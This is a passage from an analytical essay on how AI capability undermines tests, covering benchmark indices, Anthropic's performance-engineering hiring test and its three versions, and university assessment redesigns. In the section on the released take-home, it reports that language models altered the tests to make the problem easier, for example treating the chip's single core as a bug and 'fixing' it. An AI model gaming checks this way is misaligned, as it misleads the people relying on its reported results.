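|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | – | 0 |
| B | 95% | 27% | 2.9 |
| C | 100% | 73% | 4.9 |

Model B scored 95 percent on the old test, which puts its ability at log(0.95 / 0.05) ≈ 2.9 units above zero. It scored 27 percent on the new test, which puts it 1.0 unit below that test's difficulty, so the difficulty is 3.9. Model C scored 73 percent on the new test, which puts it 1.0 unit above that difficulty, so its ability is 4.9. The old test could not have measured C's lead over B, because C got a perfect score on it.

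In this example, the link between the tests depends on a single score near the ceiling. If B had scored 97 percent on the old test instead of 95, the new test's difficulty and C's ability would both be about half a unit higher. A real index uses many models and benchmarks, so one score has less influence. The index also relies on the assumption that one number can describe a model's ability on every benchmark. That number would not show that a model is excellent at proofs and poor at specifications.

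An index value also has no meaning outside its scale. Nguyen and Fithian point out that combining benchmarks in this way makes the result harder to interpret than a number of hours. A forecaster can extend the trend line, but somebody has to compare index values with results on real tasks to say what a model with a certain value could do at work.

### Messy work and direct measures

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations that convert Epoch's index into METR's task lengths with figures that OpenAI and Google had published about their own employees' use of AI. At 80 percent success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. He put the extrapolation for the most capable models on September 1, 2026, at 26.7 hours. His ratios imply that the companies' own data gave about 12 minutes for OpenAI and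 9 minutes for Google.

Some of this gap may come from the 80 percent requirement. If one request in five fails for reasons unrelated to length, such as missing information, no task is short enough to reach 80 percent. Naam responds in an addendum to several objections, including one about impossible tasks. He is criticising extrapolations, not METR's measurements. But a ratio of 33 is far too large for a forecaster to ignore, and it is unsurprising given METR's own statements.

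METR says that its tasks are "cleaner" than real work because they are self-contained and software can score them. In its studies, models did worse on messier tasks, and their results were substantially worse when people judged the whole piece of work than when automatic tests scored it. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields but very different horizons, and it expects horizons across all valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. Automatic scoring can also be too generous. Metavert reports that reviewers rejected as illegitimate at least 16 percent of apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours.

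Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of the tasks in the November update that require judgment. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Scores on a professional examination will probably follow the fast trend if it consists mainly of checkable problems, but may not if it consists of open-ended judgment.

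OpenAI's GDPval, introduced in September 2025, tests models on samples of professional work, which avoids the need to convert benchmark scores. Its tasks come from 44 occupations and include documents such as legal briefs and engineering plans. Experienced professionals compare the model's work with a human expert's without knowing which is which. In the first results, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, equalled or beat the expert in just under half of the comparisons. OpenAI reported about 71 percent for GPT-5.2 that December, but that result is too old to describe the models of late 2026.

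A rate of wins and ties, like Utah's agreement rates, doesn't show how serious the failures were. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) instead applied a fixed standard. He tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work and asked whether the results were good enough for an employee. No model met that standard, including the two at the top of Epoch's index.

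## Anthropic's engineering hiring test and its three versions

A hiring test has to show which applicants are better than others. It can stop doing so once a model performs well on the few hours of work it samples, even if the model couldn't do the whole job. Tristan Hume, in *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* (January 2026), describes how this happened twice to a test he designed at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Hume is a lead on the company's performance optimization team and has replaced the test twice.

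### A program for an imaginary chip

Performance engineers make programs run faster on particular hardware. In late 2023 Anthropic was spending heavily on accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run AI models, but had too few performance engineers to program them efficiently. Hume asked for applicants on Twitter, got more promising ones than his team could interview, and spent two weeks designing a take-home test.

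The chip in the test exists only as a Python simulation. It can carry out several kinds of instruction in the same clock cycle and apply one instruction to many numbers at once. In the first version, it also had several cores that could share the work. Candidates received a slow program that did one thing at a time, and they rewrote it to use more of the chip at once. In the first version, they also had to find and fix a bug before they could start. The score was the number of clock cycles the program took, so lower was better.

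Hume gave candidates four hours because performance work involves understanding an existing system and sometimes building tools to debug it, which is hard to test in a 50-minute interview. He avoided problems that depend on a single insight. He made the task deep enough that even strong candidates would not finish, so that scores would spread widely. Candidates did not need to know deep learning.

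Applicants could use AI on the test. Anthropic's *How to collaborate with Claude during our hiring process* tells applicants to complete take-home tests without Claude unless the company says otherwise. Hume made an exception because engineers use AI at work and because longer problems are harder for models to solve completely.

### Did the scores predict job performance?

One of the first applicants scored far higher than the rest. Soon after he joined, he found a way around a compiler bug that was blocking a launch. About 1,000 people completed the test over the next year and a half, and it helped Anthropic hire most of its performance engineers. Several of the best came straight from university, and Hume says their scores gave the team the confidence to hire them.

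This is more evidence than most employers can offer for a hiring test, but it consists of success stories, and Hume gives no correlation between scores and later performance. Like licensing boards, Anthropic also never sees how the people it rejected would have done. The cases of the new graduates are the most persuasive, because the company had little besides the test to judge them by.

### From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5

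By May 2025, more than half of the candidates would have scored higher by handing the whole task to Claude 3.7 Sonnet in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Hume then tried an unreleased version of Claude Opus 4, which beat almost every human result within the four hours.

The problem had far more depth than anyone could explore in four hours, so he started the second version at the point where Opus 4 began to struggle. The new starter code took 18,532 cycles, about an eighth of the 147,734 that Mintlify, a documentation site, lists for the slowest starting program. He added features to the chip and removed the multiple cores, which Claude already handled well. He also cut the time limit to two hours, mainly because candidates had trouble finding four free hours, which delayed hiring by weeks.

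The second version lasted several months. In a test before its November 2025 release, Claude Opus 4.5 reached the pass mark in under an hour. It then stopped, treating the chip's data-loading speed as a fixed limit, as most people did. When Hume told it what cycle count was possible, it found a way around the limit. After two hours it had matched the best human score, set by someone who relied heavily on Claude 4.

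The hint makes that result less impressive, because an ordinary candidate would not have known the number. But Hume's team then used its own harness to confirm that the model could beat the human scores in two hours.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* made the stronger claim that the model had scored higher than any human candidate ever. According to a footnote, the system got this result by selecting from many parallel attempts, and the model matched the best candidate when run in Claude Code with no time limit. The comparison also applies only to people working within two hours, and someone with unlimited time had already done substantially better than any Claude model.

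### Cycle counts depend on time and setup

Anthropic (2026) published these results with the test's code. All of them start from the second version's 18,532 cycles.

| Model | Time and setup | Cycles |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Many hours in the harness | 2,164 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Casual Claude Code session, about equal to the best human in two hours | 1,790 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2 hours in the harness | 1,579 |
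| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Many more than 2 hours in the harness | 1,548 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 11.5 hours in the harness | 1,487 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Many hours in an improved harness | 1,363 |

Opus 4.5's best result takes 24 percent fewer cycles than its casual session, a bigger difference than the 17 percent between that session and Opus 4's result. Sonnet 4.5, a smaller model, beat Opus 4.5's two-hour score when it had much more time.

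The counts also don't fall smoothly as a model improves, because some savings require an idea. In the published test, the program moves 256 inputs through 16 steps down a branching tree, and at each step it has to look up a value for every input. The programmer who wrote *Anthropics Compiler Challenge* explains why this seems to set a limit. The chip can load only two such values per cycle, so the lookups alone take

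16 × 256 / 2 = 2,048 cycles.

The way around it uses the shape of the tree. Near the top there are only a few possible values, so the program can load them once and choose among them with parts of the chip that would otherwise be idle. The lookups come in 512 groups of eight, and this trick can profitably replace more than 280 of them. Loading the other 232 takes at most

232 × 8 / 2 = 928 cycles,

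which is why a total below 1,000 is possible.

Opus 4's 2,164 cycles are just above the apparent limit of 2,048, which suggests that it never found the trick, even with many hours. Gemini 3 Pro seems to have stopped at the same place. *Solving Anthropic's Original Performance Take-Home with OpenEvolve* reports that the model, run inside a program that repeatedly mutates and selects solutions, reached 2,160 cycles in about 30 minutes for $3 and barely improved over the next two hours. A forecaster who extrapolated from either run would have expected almost no further progress, but one idea was enough to bring the cycle counts down again.

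### When scores stop separating candidates

Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 both beat most applicants, but Hume says the test could still identify the strongest candidates until Opus 4.5. In an example that shows why, five invented candidates each submit their own program or the model's, whichever is faster.

| Candidate | Working alone | With a model that reaches 3,000 | With a model that reaches 1,790 |
|---|---|---|---|
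| A | 9,000 | 3,000 | 1,790 |
| B | 5,000 | 3,000 | 1,790 |
| C | 3,500 | 3,000 | 1,790 |
| D | 2,400 | 2,400 | 1,790 |
| E | 1,900 | 1,900 | 1,790 |

The weaker model makes candidates A, B and C look the same, which hardly matters to an employer who wants to hire only D or E. With the stronger model, all five get the same score, so the employer can't use the scores to choose between them, even though the task is as realistic as before.

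Hume's criterion was that a test has to be replaced when its scores no longer separate the people it is meant to separate, even if its content still resembles the job. How soon that happens depends on the test's purpose. A licensing examination that allowed AI would stop working as soon as a model reached the pass mark, because it is meant to separate people just above the mark from people just below it. A test for choosing the best few applicants can remain useful until a model matches those applicants.

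The test stopped distinguishing between applicants because they all had access to the same strong assistant. Scores had not reached a ceiling, since nobody had come close to the lowest possible cycle count within two hours, and the task still distinguished one model from another.

Such a test can fail even when scores vary widely. Some candidates would run the model once, while others would pay for many parallel attempts or already have a good harness. Their scores would differ, as the results for Opus 4.5 do, but partly because of money and preparation. An employer has to check that scores still correlate with something it cares about, such as the quality of candidates' earlier work.

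### Why Hume rejected a ban and a higher bar

Some of Hume's colleagues suggested banning AI from the test. He thought a ban would be hard to enforce when candidates took the test at home. He also argued that people still contribute a great deal to Anthropic's work alongside AI, so a test that allows AI should be able to identify the people who do this well.

Enforcement is the weaker of his two reasons, because an employer can supervise the test. TechSpot's *Anthropic manager drops coding interviews after realizing Claude is better at them* (2026) cites an October survey by the job site ZipRecruiter, in which about 70 percent of 1,500 employers had moved skills tests to supervised or in-person sessions. A supervised version of the original test would have distinguished strong candidates from weak ones again. It might have kept most of its predictive value, since the models available to the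 first candidates were too weak to do much of the work for them.

The second reason is better. Hume says that Anthropic's performance engineers now spend their time on difficult debugging, system design, performance analysis, checking that systems are correct, and simplifying Claude's code. A person who quickly optimises small programs by hand may not be good at these things. With a ban, the test would have ranked candidates clearly on a skill that the job now needs less.

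Other colleagues wanted to keep the test and require candidates to do substantially better than Claude Code alone, which amounts to grading only what a person adds to the model's result. Hume objected that candidates would be too slow to direct Claude. People usually spent half of the two hours reading and understanding the problem, so they would always be catching up with changes Claude had already made, and their best strategy might be to watch.

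That objection depends on the two-hour limit. Someone with a whole day would have time to understand Claude's program and look for what it had missed, as Hume did when he supplied the cycle count. AI agents still need such help. *Omokage* (2026), a November study of agents that optimise programs for graphics chips, judged only 6 of 840 decisions to stop work justified. The large Claude models mostly kept going without further gains, while some of the Gemini models and OpenAI's Codex models mostly stopped for no good reason. It may be worth testing whether candidates can tell when more improvement is possible, but they need time to show it.

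### A realistic problem that failed

Hume first tried to replace the test with another realistic problem. He chose one of the harder optimisations he had done at Anthropic, which involved transposing data (turning its rows into columns) on a TPU, Google's AI chip. This was hard because the memory is divided into banks, and simultaneous requests to the same bank are handled one at a time. Claude helped him build a simplified version in under a day.

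Opus 4.5 avoided the problem by rewriting the program so that the whole calculation ran in transposed form and the data never had to move. This would not have worked in the real case, so Hume changed the task to rule it out. The model then failed to find the most efficient solution, and Hume seemed to have his new test. But when he checked again with a setting that gave the model longer to think, it solved the problem.

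Hume attributes the model's success to his choice of topic. Engineers have struggled with bank conflicts on many kinds of hardware, so the model had probably seen plenty of similar work in training. The episode also shows how easily a test's owner can stop checking too early. If Hume had trusted the run at the ordinary setting, any candidate who chose the longer setting could have had the answer. Owners should try a new test several times with the strongest setup available to candidates.

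### Puzzles with tiny instruction sets

For the third version, Hume looked for something a model was unlikely to have seen. He borrowed the idea from the puzzle games of the studio Zachtronics. In one of them, *Shenzhen I/O*, the player writes programs for chips that each hold only about ten instructions and one or two numbers. Ordinary programming habits don't work there. A good solution may store information in the program's current position instead of in memory.

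Candidates now get a set of such puzzles and try to solve each with as few instructions as possible. Opus 4.5 failed the first one Hume wrote. He added more and had colleagues less familiar with the problem confirm that they could still beat Claude. He deliberately supplied no debugging tools. Candidates decide whether to write their own, ask a model to make some, or do without, and that judgment is part of what he wants to see.

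Using several separate puzzles should also reduce the effect of luck. In the original test, a candidate who got stuck early could lose most of their score.

According to Hume, early scores matched the quality of candidates' past work, and one of his most capable colleagues beat every candidate. This is encouraging, but he gives no figures. Past work is also easier to match than future performance, because the company could already see it on an application.

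### What the puzzles gave up

Hume regrets the change. He writes that the original worked because it resembled real work, and that the new one works because it "simulates novel work". The puzzles have some relevance, since performance engineers do meet unfamiliar chips, but no one's job at Anthropic is to write ten-instruction programs for imaginary devices. The new test therefore relies more on the assumption that scores predict job performance, which is already the weakest part of the case for most professional tests.

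The original test was also an imperfect match for the job. *Anthropics Compiler Challenge* calls it "an OK proxy" for work on compilers, the programs that translate code into instructions for a chip. The test's simulated chip has no delays between instructions and no cache, the small fast memory that complicates most real optimisation. The writer also preferred the task without a time limit.

Tasks chosen because a model fails them may not distinguish good engineers from poor ones. The bottle-counting question in the OECD's numeracy test, for example, was hard for AI in 2016 but easy for most adults, so it would have been useless for ranking applicants. A replacement test needs tasks on which the model does badly and people differ in ways that matter at work. Hume has checked the first condition carefully, but his evidence for the second is still limited.

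### How long can a test stay unfamiliar?

A puzzle's novelty depends on what a particular model has learned, which can change with each release. Candidates may also describe the puzzles online, and developers and applicants can learn from Hume's own article which games to study. New puzzles of the same type would deal with leaked answers, but they would not help against a model that had become good at that type.

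A model can also get better at unfamiliar problems. The clearest evidence comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive environments that the test-taker has to work out without instructions. When ARC Prize launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment, while the leading models scored under 1 percent. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) put that model at 30.2 percent in July. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup and 100 percent on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. ARC-AGI-3 is not a programming test, but it was built to be unfamiliar, and most of that protection was gone after about eight months.

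Anthropic does not appear to have published any result for a later model on the third version. TechSpot still described it as the current test on October 30, 2026, and Anthropic's page for Hume's article, which the company had modified earlier that month, still mentioned only three versions. This is weak evidence that the test still works, since a company has good reasons not to announce that applicants can pass its hiring test with a model. Given how far models have advanced since Opus 4.5, it would be surprising if the best of them still could not solve the original puzzles.

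### Later results on the released test

Anthropic released the original problem publicly in January 2026, with the second version's instructions and single core, and invited anyone who got below 1,487 cycles to send in their code. None of the first day's entries below 1,300 cycles was valid, because in each case a language model had altered the tests to make the problem easier. Anthropic describes one trick in which a model treats the chip's single core as a bug and "fixes" it.

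People with unlimited time soon reached that level without cheating. *I tried Anthropic's Performance Takehome* (2026) reports a score of 1,218 on February 9. *Beating Claude at the Kernel Optimization Challenge* reports a score of 1,158 at about the same time, which ranked only 32nd on a community leaderboard. Entrants could use AI, so these are not purely human scores, but they support Hume's view that people still had an advantage when given more than a few hours.

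Newer models then caught up with many of them. In *Trying auto-research with Anthropic's performance engineering take-home test*, GPT-5.4 reached 1,347 cycles with about five short sentences from its user, who had to restart it when it sometimes stopped early. Paradigm's *About the Anthropic Take-Home Challenge* lists reference results for later models. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1,378 in three hours and Claude Fable 5 scored 999 in four hours, each from a single prompt. GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, scored 1,990 in three hours and 1,404 in 48.

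Paradigm warns that these are single runs that others may not be able to reproduce. Fable 5 may also have learned from posted solutions. And since Anthropic has kept its best human score secret, outsiders can't tell whether 999 beats it. But wherever the model's ability comes from, an applicant with Fable 5 can get far below 1,487 without understanding the chip, so the untimed challenge is no longer a useful way to find engineers either.

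### Employers that keep the realism

Felix Rieseberg, another Anthropic manager, stopped giving coding interviews in October 2026 for a different reason, which he explains in *Hunger beats tenure* (2026). Anthropic's live interviews exclude AI by default, so they could presumably still separate good unaided programmers from poor ones. But Rieseberg says this difference no longer matters much, because his most effective engineers succeed regardless of how well they do on such exercises.

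He is more confident than his evidence warrants. The engineers on his teams had probably all passed a coding interview, and among people selected that way, even a useful test can look unrelated to performance. But others also look for other qualities. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that the company's hiring managers increasingly emphasise autonomy and judgment over technical expertise and implementation.

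TechSpot reports that Rieseberg has not settled on a replacement and for now looks for small prototypes in applicants' portfolios. The research company Elicit has rebuilt its interviews around the use of agents. Its *Engineering interviews in the era of agents* describes assessing how well candidates direct AI, make product and technical decisions, and recognise when to intervene. This keeps the test close to the job, but it relies on an interviewer's opinion instead of a cycle count.

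A May 2026 contest suggests that realistic tasks can still have objective scores if people have enough time. Teams at the machine learning conference MLSys competed to produce fast programs for Nvidia's Blackwell chips. SyFI (2026), a team at the University of Washington, won one of the tracks with code that AI agents wrote and no human edited, so the team's contribution was to organise the agents' work. An employer could measure that skill by the speed of the final program, but probably not in the two hours that an applicant can spare.

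## Rewriting the criteria for university coursework

An employer can drop a hiring test as soon as it stops distinguishing between applicants, but a university has to be more careful because students also learn by doing coursework. An assignment that no longer measures a skill may still be a good way to learn it. Lecturers also need to know how students use a model and what they can do afterwards without it, which the model's score from completing the course on its own doesn't show.

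### Three studies of students writing specifications

Courses in formal methods, the techniques for specifying and verifying software mathematically, have supplied some of this evidence. In spring 2023, teachers at Brown University gave the 64 students in one such course free access to an OpenAI model inside their code editor. *Generating Programs Trivially* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2023) reports that the students hardly used it. The teachers had set aside $2,500 for the experiment and spent $1.16. Students sent 293 prompts in ten weeks, most of them near the start, when a lab session introduced the tool. Of those who gave reasons for using it so little, 57 percent thought it might interfere with their learning, and 27 percent were afraid of breaking the course rules, although the rules allowed it. The tool was also awkward to use because it kept no record of earlier questions and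 couldn't see the rest of a student's code.

In *Do AI assistants help students write formal specifications?* (2025), Capozucca, Yampolskyi and colleagues at the University of Luxembourg measured whether ChatGPT improved undergraduates' work. The students were learning the B-method, which, like TLA+, describes a system through variables, operations that change them, and invariants. After seven weeks of teaching, they had two hours to write a specification without AI. They later did a similar exercise with ChatGPT. Two instructors marked every specification.

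| | Students | Average without ChatGPT | Average with ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 6 | 77.9% | 59.8% |
| May 2024 | 10 | 73.3% | 70.9% |

ChatGPT evidently did not help much, but the study can't show that it did harm. Without a control group, it can't rule out that the second exercise was harder. The first exercise counted for 30 percent of the course mark, while students had no incentive to take part in the second. The instructors also asked students to reuse as much of ChatGPT's output as they could without sacrificing correctness, which they might not have done otherwise. Students who relied on ChatGPT least wrote the best specifications, but they may have been stronger students who needed it less.

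Carreira, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Help Students Prove Software Correctness?*, used a better design and got the opposite result. Fourteen master's students at the University of Porto each solved two problems in Dafny, one with GPT-4.1 and one without, in random order and with 30 minutes for each. They averaged 17.39 out of 20 with the model and 9.36 without it. All 14 passed with help, but only five passed alone. (The paper puts the average gain at 5.04 points, which must be a mistake. The two averages are 8.03 points apart, and 8.03 is also the middle of the paper's confidence interval.)

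The model helped most on the parts where the researchers had already written the specification and students only had to write matching code. Students averaged 19.52 on those parts and 15.26 on the parts where they also had to write the specification. In that second group, their specifications scored about three points lower than their code.

A high mark in this study is weak evidence of the student's own ability. One participant wrote no code for the unaided problem and scored zero, then scored 19 with the model. Another solved a whole problem by pasting in the file with the instruction "solve this". A third got a correct solution, did not realise it was correct, and asked the model to change it.

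### What stronger models have probably changed

Capozucca and colleagues concluded that lecturers could safely allow ChatGPT, because the quality of a specification still depended on the student. They expected this to change, and suggested that lecturers repeat the study to see how close the AI was getting to the pass mark (50 percent on their course). Nobody appears to have published such a rerun with a current model.

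Indirect evidence suggests that the advice to allow ChatGPT is out of date. The Luxembourg students had access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. By early 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 together could annotate nearly all of a set of small Dafny programs without a student's help. Faria and colleagues, who ran that test, also gave seven master's students six verification tasks each, half with an AI specification tool and half by hand, and report clear gains with the tool. Students have also become less reluctant to use AI. *Toward AI-Resilient Assessment in Computer Science Courses in an AI-Native World* (Shrivastava, 2026) cites a 2026 survey of British undergraduates, which found that 94 percent used generative AI to help with assessed work.

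Models still have trouble writing formal specifications when the code they are given is wrong. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) tested models on plain-English requirements paired with programs, some of which didn't meet the requirements. When the program was faulty, models often wrote a specification that was too weak to expose the fault or that copied it, and better prompting didn't fully fix this. A lecturer could therefore give students a requirement and a program that violates it, and ask for a specification that the program fails. For now, this exercise should reward students who read the requirement closely, though the lecturer would have to test it on each new model.

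### An engineering course that shifted its weights

AI makes some of an assignment's criteria easier to meet than others. *When AI Can Build It, What Should We Assess?* (Shakiba, October 2026) describes a postgraduate engineering course at the University of Sydney where 87 students in 17 teams could delegate much of their work to AI. Each team first built a software library that helps autonomous systems perceive their surroundings and navigate. In the second assignment, each team had to extend its own library, so it had to deal with any early mistakes.

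With AI's help, students found it comparatively easy to make software that installed properly, keep the repository (the shared store of code and its history) tidy, and divide the code into sensible parts. These criteria had traditionally set a minimum standard of quality. Teams still differed widely in how well they integrated components, diagnosed failures and justified engineering trade-offs.

Shakiba responded by giving integration and improvement over the first version more prominence in the second assignment. Students also had to document where they had adapted AI-generated components, what they had checked before adding them, and which AI suggestions they had rejected. He kept the easier criteria because software that doesn't install is still bad.

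He gives no numerical weights, so the ones in this example are invented, as are the two students' marks.

| Criterion | Old weight | New weight | Student A | Student B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Installation | 25% | 10% | 100 | 80 |
| Repository order and code structure | 35% | 15% | 90 | 70 |
| Integration | 20% | 40% | 60 | 80 |
| Diagnosis and trade-offs | 20% | 35% | 50 | 80 |
| **Total with old weights** | | | **78.5** | **76.5** |
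| **Total with new weights** | | | **65** | **78.5** |

Student A, who has tidy software but understands less of how it fits together, leads under the old weights and falls well behind under the new ones.

The ranking changes only because B hasn't used AI to tidy up. If both students had full marks on the first two criteria, B would lead by 92 to 82 under the old weights and by 85 to 66.5 under the new ones. As with syntax in SysMoBench, a criterion that everyone meets no longer affects the ranking. The Luxembourg rubric had such a criterion even before AI was any help. It gave 5 percent for initialising the variables, and every participant got full marks for that in both exercises.

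The stronger reason for reweighting is that the old weights let a team pass with no credit for integration or diagnosis. The pass mark is 50, and the first two criteria alone are worth 60 points under the old weights. Under the new weights they are worth 25, so a team would need at least 25 more points from the parts where students still differ.

Shakiba's account is a teacher's report on a course that was still running. It has no comparison group and no analysis of marks, so it can't show that the new rubric measures competence better. Shakiba recognises that reweighting also has a weakness, because a student can ask AI to write the code, the record of AI use and the justification of the trade-offs. Evidence that looks independent may then all come from one conversation with a model.

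Someone has to question the student in person, and that takes time. From the fourth week, staff asked each student about their progress at weekly team meetings, but gave no marks for the answers. After each eight-minute demonstration of the first assignment, markers had two minutes for questions, enough for one student to answer, or occasionally two. Shakiba wants to extend the questions to about seven minutes. For 17 teams, this would add less than an hour and a half per assignment, which seems well worth spending to hear more than one student explain the team's work.

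### Grading only what exceeds an AI baseline

Shrivastava, a computer scientist at Rice University, would change what earns marks altogether. In June 2026 he proposed that advanced courses let students use AI freely and give extra credit only for results that AI could not have produced alone. The proposal works like this:

1. The lecturer sets a task that software can score on several measures, such as speed and memory use.
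2. Before releasing the task, the lecturer has AI systems attempt it many times, with the same kind of feedback that students will get, and freezes the results as the baseline.
3. The lecturer finds the *Pareto frontier* of the baseline, meaning the submissions that no other submission matches or beats on every measure.
4. A student's *surplus* is the extra region of the score chart that the student's submission covers beyond that frontier.
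5. A submission with no surplus gets the baseline grade for this component. A surplus above a fixed threshold adds to it.

Suppose the software scores speed and memory saving from 0 to 10, with higher numbers better. The frontier has two AI submissions. One scores 8 for speed and 4 for memory, and the other scores 4 and 8. Each covers the rectangle between zero and its scores, so together they cover

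8 × 4 + 4 × 8 − 4 × 4 = 48 units of area,

where the last term removes the overlap. A student who scores 7 and 3 adds nothing, because the first AI submission is better on both measures. A student who scores 7 and 6 has found a balance that neither AI submission offers and adds

(7 − 4) × (6 − 4) = 6 units.

If the baseline grade is 70, the threshold is 3 units and each further unit is worth five marks, this student gets

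70 + 5 × (6 − 3) = 85.

The threshold combines an allowance for measurement error with an allowance for what a student could gain just by paying for more AI attempts. The lecturer estimates that gain by having AI systems try to beat the frozen baseline before the course begins, then adds a safety margin. Shrivastava proves that, if these allowances are large enough, a submission made by AI alone gets no more than the baseline grade, without anyone having to work out who wrote the code.

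Shrivastava designed an assignment on *Bloom filters*, compact records of which items are in a set. A Bloom filter never misses an item that is in the set but sometimes reports one that isn't, and the student has to balance these false alarms against memory use and speed. He planned to use the assignment at Rice in autumn 2026. The paper includes no classroom results.

Some of Tristan Hume's colleagues had a similar idea for Anthropic's hiring test, but he objected that applicants would spend their two hours catching up with the model. Students who have several weeks have a better chance of getting further. But the proposal has to account for new models, unequal access to AI, and students who are still learning the basics.

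A new model can make the baseline obsolete in the middle of a term. If a model released in week six scores 7 and 6 from a single prompt, anyone who pastes in the task gets 85. Adding the new result to the baseline would fix that, but it would also reduce the first student's surplus from 6 to zero for the same work. Shrivastava says that his guarantees hold only for the declared baseline, and that the lecturer must revise the assignment if later AI attempts exceed the margin. Revising it works between terms but is unfair during one. Lecturers could limit the damage by freezing the baseline just before the assignment starts and keeping the assignment short.

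The threshold only partly solves the problem of unequal access. It keeps a rich student with no ideas from gaining an advantage, since it covers what AI can do alone. But suppose two students have the same good idea, worth 4 units of surplus, and only one can afford to have a model try hundreds of variations, which raises the surplus to 6. With a threshold of 3, the poorer student gets 75 and the richer one 85. Shrivastava limits how many times each student can query the official scoring server, which narrows the gap but doesn't stop a student from running private experiments. Raising the threshold to 6 would make the grades equal by giving both students 70. It would be fairer for the university to give every student the same model and budget.

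The scheme is least useful for students who can't yet beat the baseline. A student who has understood Bloom filters for the first time may get 70, and so may one who pasted the question into an AI, although only the first has learned what the course teaches. Shrivastava accepts that a skill can be worth teaching as a foundation even if it produces no surplus, and that introductory courses may need short tests without AI. But he suggests that such foundations may not deserve to be the main basis for grades in a senior course. He also wants supporting evidence, such as design reports and oral checks, before anyone treats surplus as a sign of skill.

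That goes too far. Nearly everyone is worse than the available tools for a long time while learning, and grades during that time should show whether a student is making progress. Surplus seems better suited to a small part of the mark in a final-year course, where some students can improve on what a model produces.

### Measuring the human contribution

A student can also contribute to work that doesn't beat any baseline, for example by noticing that the model has misread the question. In November, Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) published a statistical framework for measuring such contributions in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*. They work for the Straits Institute for Applied AI, which is developing a commercial test of how well people work with AI.

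Their central idea is the *AI floor*, the chance that a candidate passes a question by the best available method that takes hardly any effort or skill, such as sending back the AI's answer unread. Let F be the chance that the candidate can do the human part of the question and c the floor. A candidate who can't do the human part falls back on the easy method, so the chance of passing is

P = F + (1 − F) × c.

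If one candidate has a 40 percent chance of doing the human part and another has an 80 percent chance, their chances of passing are 40 points apart when the floor is zero. With a floor of 50 percent, their chances become 70 and 90 percent, only 20 points apart. Examiners use the same formula to account for guessing on multiple-choice questions, but a good model, unlike a guess, can be right nearly every time.

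The floor therefore determines how many questions a test needs. For questions that half the candidates of a given ability could manage without the easy method, the share of information that remains is (1 − c) / (1 + c):

| AI floor | Information that remains | Questions needed to replace one with no floor |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 82% | 1.2 |
| 20% | 67% | 1.5 |
| 50% | 33% | 3 |
| 90% | 5% | 19 |

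An examiner can measure the floor before any candidate sits the test by pasting the question into the model repeatedly and marking the answers. Five failures in a row show only that the floor is below 45 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Showing that it is below 10 percent takes 29 failures in a row.

Peh and colleagues ran about 700 such trials on draft questions and found that many familiar ways of making a task harder had no effect. The model followed a rule in the instructions in 10 runs out of 10, noticed two conflicting figures every time, and corrected every error in a draft when it also had the source. Small changes in wording mattered more. On one question, adding six facts that did not change the task for a human reduced a telltale mistake from nine runs in 10 to four in 10.

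A question can pass this check and still be easy to beat. Ten of the 16 questions stopped a candidate who pasted everything in at once, but only three of those ten held up under all conditions against cleverer low-effort methods, such as pasting the task in pieces or relaying each new message to the AI.

Questions are more robust when they depend on something the AI can't supply at the time. Examiners may release information after the candidate has started, or ask candidates about their own finished work with the AI switched off. An answer about the work counts as correct if it describes the work accurately, even where the work is wrong, because the marks for the work already reflect the mistake. Universities could adopt this kind of questioning now, and it would have been useful long before ChatGPT. Peh and colleagues cite research from 2021 in which about a third of programming students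 struggled to explain code they had submitted, including many whose code had passed every test.

The evidence for the framework is still limited. It comes from one model and simulated candidates. The team also revised the questions until that model failed them, which makes the results look better than they would with another model. Only one of 155 simulated copiers reached the passing standard, but nobody has shown that real people who pass are better at their jobs. A lecturer with one assignment a month also can't run the statistics properly. Pasting the assignment into a current model ten times before setting it takes an hour and is still worth doing.

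### When the construct itself changes

Peh and colleagues count a person's work with AI as part of the construct they want to measure. In *When the Target Domain Changes*, Gui (2026) asks what happens to a test when the activity it was meant to predict starts to involve AI. His example is the English test that universities require of many foreign applicants.

English tests for university admission measure how well applicants read and write without help, and universities treat the scores as evidence that applicants can cope with a course in English. But students increasingly use AI to summarise readings, translate and revise drafts, sometimes with the university's approval. This has changed the abilities that academic work requires without a matching change in the tests or in how people interpret the scores, a problem Gui calls *AI-mediated construct drift*. The usual quality checks wouldn't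 reveal it, because markers could still agree with one another and scores could still match those on other tests of unaided English.

Gui still sees a use for the old tests, because somebody who can't read English well can't tell whether an AI summary is accurate. He wants test owners to claim only that the score measures *unaided* academic English, and to gather separate evidence about work with AI by giving every candidate the same restricted assistant. In his sample task, the assistant may explain words and point out incoherent passages but may not write the argument. The candidate must also use the sources to find and correct two factual errors in an AI-generated summary.

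He separates unaided English, English used with AI support, and general skill with AI, partly for fairness. Native speakers don't usually take these tests, so if the tests began to measure general AI skills, foreign applicants would have to meet a requirement that native speakers don't face.

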